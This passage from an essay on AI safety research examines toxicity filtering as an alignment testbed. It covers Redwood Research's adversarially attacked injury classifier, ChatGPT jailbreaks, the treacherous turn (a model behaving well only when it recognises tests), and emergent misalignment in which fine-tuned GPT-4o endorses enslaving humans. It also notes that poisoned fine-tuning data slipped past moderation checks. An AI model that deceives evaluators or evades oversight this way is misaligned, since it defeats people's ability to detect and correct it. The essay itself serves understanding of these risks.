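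Objective gaming is a closer match. Their example is a summarisation model that eventually scored highly on a learned reward but poorly with human readers. DeepMind's detoxification study found a similar gap later that year, when most of the text scored as highly toxic from strictly filtered models turned out to be harmless. Toxicity was therefore a reasonable subject for studying flawed measures, but not for studying faults that evaluators can't see.

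### Practising on models that know more than their supervisors

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, argued for practising alignment on existing models. Cotra worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy but was giving a personal view. GPT-3 seemed to have learned enough about medicine to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, yet it tended to imitate a random internet user. Cotra wanted researchers to find out how people could get a model's best advice when it had more knowledge of the subject than they did.

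One proposal, "sandwiching", uses a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. For example, researchers might first train a model to write short programs with feedback from expert programmers. They would then try to match its performance using feedback only from people who can't code, perhaps with help from other models that explain the code or break the problem into parts. Comparing the result with the expert-trained model would show whether the method worked.

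Cotra discussed the objection that researchers should instead work on "getting models to never use racist slurs" and similar kinds of reliability. Cotra replied that both kinds of work were valuable, but that preventing specific bad behaviours was somewhat less exciting because it seldom tests whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Most readers, for example, can recognise a slur without help. Reliability also already had a larger academic field than alignment, and companies needed it to sell their products. Cotra therefore supports using current models as a testbed, but gives only limited support to using toxicity as the test.

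Labeling text in a dialect fits Cotra's sandwiching proposal better than labeling slurs does. Annotators called fewer tweets in African-American English (AAE) offensive when they knew the likely dialect. A sandwiching experiment could give annotators who don't speak AAE machine translations or explanations, then test whether their labels matched those of AAE speakers. This would be a small case of the problem Cotra described, and it would also help AAE speakers, whom toxicity classifiers had served badly.

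### Redwood Research's story-writing model

Redwood Research, a non-profit alignment group, tested the idea more directly with a model that writes fiction. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*) treated any sentence in which a character was injured as a catastrophe. Injuries were easy for ordinary people to recognise, and small models could learn the task fairly well. The project came from Paul Christiano, who had helped to introduce RLHF. Its original aim was to build a system that never described an injury, as far as anyone could tell.

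The researchers assumed that people could recognise a catastrophe when they examined one, but could not check every output after release. People might label tens of thousands of examples for training, while a deployed system might produce hundreds of millions of outputs. The classifier therefore had to learn from the labelled examples how to avoid failures on outputs that nobody had checked.

A language model with 2.7 billion weights read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. A classifier with 304 million weights then accepted or rejected the proposal, like the output filters used against toxicity. The researchers trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, counting "Unsure" as an injury. They then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each:

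1. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the versions that still got past the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that showed which words mattered most to the classifier and suggested replacements.

Ziegler and colleagues called their approach most similar to Facebook's "build it, break it, fix it" work on offensive messages. Facebook's workers found their classifier easy to fool at first, but Redwood's contractors soon had enough trouble fooling theirs that they needed a tool to help them.

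The classifier's cut-off was very strict. It rejected any sentence to which it gave more than about a 0.2 percent chance of an injury.

| Measure | Before the attacks | After training on all three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless examples rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Preference for filtered over unfiltered text (50% means no difference) | 49.3% | 49.4% |
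| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The filter barely reduced quality, even though it rejected about a quarter of harmless text. A writer could try another sentence when one was rejected, so strict filtering didn't have to make the writing worse, as people debating detoxification often assumed it would. Ziegler and colleagues did not know whether this would hold for more open-ended tasks. A chatbot asked about gay rights, for instance, can't always replace a wrongly rejected answer with one on another subject.

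Training on the attacks roughly doubled the time people needed to find another failure. It had no measurable effect on random failures, but the test had little chance of detecting one. Two observed failures are consistent with a long-run average of about 0.2 to 7 failures in tests of that size.

The final classifier would have accepted about 73,700 harmless examples in the random test along with the two injuries it missed, so about one accepted example in 37,000 contained an injury. That would be an excellent result for a filter against insults. For a failure that must never happen, it is far too high, and lower rates are expensive to verify. If a system passes n random tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below p when

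(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ≈ 3/p

People would have to check about 3 million examples and find no failures to establish a failure rate below one in a million. Redwood's random test had 100,033 examples. This is one reason to search for failures deliberately, as the contractors did.

### What Redwood's failure showed

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (September 2022), Daniel Ziegler judged that the team had fallen "well short" of its target. The team regretted the misleading impression given by the overly positive tone of its first announcement. After publication, one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage that explicitly described a violent death. The classifier gave it a 0.10 percent chance of containing an injury.

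Ziegler also suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the contractors' attacks, with little benefit elsewhere. The team had updated the model only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could reuse a successful trick many times. The team had also told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, which led them to submit borderline injuries rather than the blatant ones that mattered most.

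The most important criticism was that a classifier could miss an injury just because it failed to understand the story. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes without being any better aligned. Ziegler proposed studying failures that only a competent model can produce. If only vivid descriptions of injuries counted, a very weak model would almost never produce one, and a model that did would have the knowledge it needed to stop. Insults are closer to this kind of failure than implied injuries are, since a model has to write fairly well to produce a fluent insult.

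Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a similar distinction in *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* (2022). He thought any AI capable enough to be dangerous would probably understand the world well, so mistakes caused by poor understanding should disappear. He was less sure whether an AI, however capable, would correctly infer people's wishes from a limited set of examples.

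Alexander took a middle position in December 2022, after users had found many ways to make ChatGPT break OpenAI's rules. He argued that OpenAI had worked hard to stop its chatbot from saying racist things, so its failure showed that a leading company could not fully control its own product, whether or not one cared about the racist output itself. He thought that collecting failures and training them away might eventually be good enough for a chatbot, but not for a system that could cause a disaster by failing once or that behaved well only when watched.

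If a company can't reliably prevent a simple, visible fault, people have reason to doubt that it can prevent a subtle one. Success at preventing the simple fault would be much weaker evidence of safety. Ziegler's criticism limits even the inference from failure, because some early failures came from poor understanding and are weak evidence about the goals of a more capable system.

### Systems that understand their overseers

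Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he argued that many of the alignment problems of superintelligence will not naturally appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. If so, success with weak systems can't show that those problems have been solved.

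The standard example is the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well during training because it knows it is being tested, then acts on other goals once it is free to. Suppose a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99 percent of tests, a developer who runs 1,000 will see about ten failures. If it recognises 99.99 percent, the developer will probably see none, although the model behaves just as badly outside the tests. A model that understands more will have fewer accidental failures like those of Redwood's classifier, but its deliberate failures will be harder to find.

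Cotra conceded that practice on existing models did not directly address treachery, which she called a weakness of the proposed projects. She argued that milder forms of treachery would probably appear first, giving researchers a chance to study them before they became catastrophic. She also expected much of the risk to come from more ordinary mistakes, which practical experience could help to prevent.

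Supervision also gets harder as systems become more capable. In a 2023 statement cited in MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, wrote that RLHF relies on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are. Toxicity training rarely reaches that limit, because people can read a remark and judge whether it is offensive, even if they disagree with each other. They may be unable to judge a million lines of code or a plan that depends on unfamiliar science.

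Ziegler gave a reason for more optimism. The catastrophes that Redwood worried about most, such as an AI hacking its own data centre and feeding false information to the operators, require great skill. A system with the right incentives should easily avoid them by not attempting them. The difficulty is giving it those incentives, which a filter that catches rude words does not do.

According to Cotra, MIRI's Yudkowsky was cautiously optimistic about research on language models compared with other alignment work outside the institute. He put more emphasis on understanding a model's answers and decisions, such as by finding GPT-3's medical knowledge and checking that the model was using it. His objection therefore applies much more to judging a model by its outward behaviour than to studying existing models.

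### The argument over the word "safety"

The dispute over names was partly about who would get attention. In March 2024, Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quoted Yudkowsky's complaint that most people working on AI bias had been "very scornful of extinction risk from AI". He guessed that they wanted to broaden every term for efforts to prevent extinction in order to end those efforts. The article came soon after Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as Black, and advocates feared that such incidents would discredit the whole field. Semafor also quoted the opposing argument that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy.

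Yudkowsky presented his account of their motives as a guess. A simpler explanation is that two groups had used the word "safety" for different problems before chatbots brought them together. Online platforms already had "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harassment and pornography, and Facebook's researchers were writing about "dialogue safety" in 2019.

The terms also kept changing within the field. *Alignment and safety part one* quotes its author's 2021 PhD thesis, which said that "AI safety" had until recently been the most common name for technical work on reducing existential risk from AI, but that "AI alignment" had become more popular. The essay also describes a researcher who recently claimed to do "just" alignment and not "that crazy safety stuff", and suggests that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

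*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines a broad definition of AI safety that covers any project meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which clearly includes content filtering. The paper argues that many safety researchers would probably accept this definition if presented with it, but that members of the field often speak and act as though the field were narrower. The broad definition makes the field's name easier to justify, but it doesn't help a funder decide which harm to work on first.

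It is harder to tell whether content filtering took resources from other work. In 2021 Cotra guessed that alignment research outside human-feedback projects received tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI as a whole received tens of billions. Companies had commercial reasons to prevent offensive output, so much of the money they spent on it would probably not have gone to research on extinction risk otherwise. Cotra also argued that a very small field can benefit from more people, who provide mentors, colleagues and an audience. Anthropic's researchers used their harmless assistant as a "laboratory for alignment", so in that case at least, content filtering and alignment research shared staff and experiments. Content filtering may still have drawn attention away from other risks, because a company can point to a polite chatbot as evidence of safety and the public may not ask what the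 evidence covers.

### Toxicity as a present harm

Researchers in AI ethics objected to the choice between testbed and distraction for a different reason. People were already encountering abuse and stereotypes, so the work was worth doing even if it had no connection to a future superintelligence. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that enormous web datasets over-represent dominant viewpoints and are too large to document properly. They recommended selecting training data carefully instead of collecting everything and cleaning it afterwards. They also warned that filtering pages by a list of bad words could suppress LGBTQ communities online, and the study of C4 supported this warning later that year.

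Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe criticised the alignment framework more directly in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a 2020 workshop paper. They examined real failures of AI systems and concluded that describing them mainly as departures from a designer's intent left out too much, and that explaining a failure also required studying the people and institutions around the system.

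In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton and colleagues called poor performance for speakers of some dialects important but outside the paper's scope, because they were focusing on unintended harms from designers' mistakes. Yet the detoxification experiments showed that trying to correct one such mistake could make a model worse at African American English, a harm that such a narrow scope can hide.

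Others tried to bring the two groups together. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that the division was a mistake, since present decisions affect later risks and the groups could learn from each other. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone went further in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), pointing out that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine several distinctions, including how capable the systems are and how soon, how certain and how extreme the effects are. Although chatbot toxicity is immediate and well documented while extinction is uncertain and extreme, whether training removes a behaviour or only hides it matters for both.

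### Emergent misalignment and the "toxic persona"

Experiments in 2025 gave researchers new evidence about how toxic language relates to other misbehaviour. In the first, published that February as *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The misaligned answers included statements that AI should enslave humans.

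In the control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the context of the request as well as the code. Unlike a model that had merely lost its safety training, the misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, so a developer who tested only refusals could have missed the problem.

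In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the cause. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad data. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it was most active on the words of morally dubious characters. Increasing its activity made a normal model give misaligned answers, and reducing it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

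This is evidence that toxic speech and broader misconduct share some internal mechanisms, at least in these models, a connection that the distraction argument tends to leave out. Research on how a network represents toxicity could therefore help with problems unrelated to insults. It also gives some support to the idea that a model needs to represent toxicity clearly before developers can control it, which was the argument for adding 4chan posts to the training data.

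The results are much less favourable to content filters. The insecure code contained no abuse for a toxicity classifier to detect. In the experiments by Graham and colleagues, the answers that shifted a model's politics had also passed OpenAI's moderation check. Filters can miss such data because they check the content of each example, and fine-tuning can teach a model something that no single example states.

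Neither experiment from 2025 settles the question of deliberate deception. The misaligned GPT-4o openly told researchers that humans should be enslaved, a failure that people can observe and correct. A system that understood its overseers and wanted to mislead them would have good reason to answer politely.
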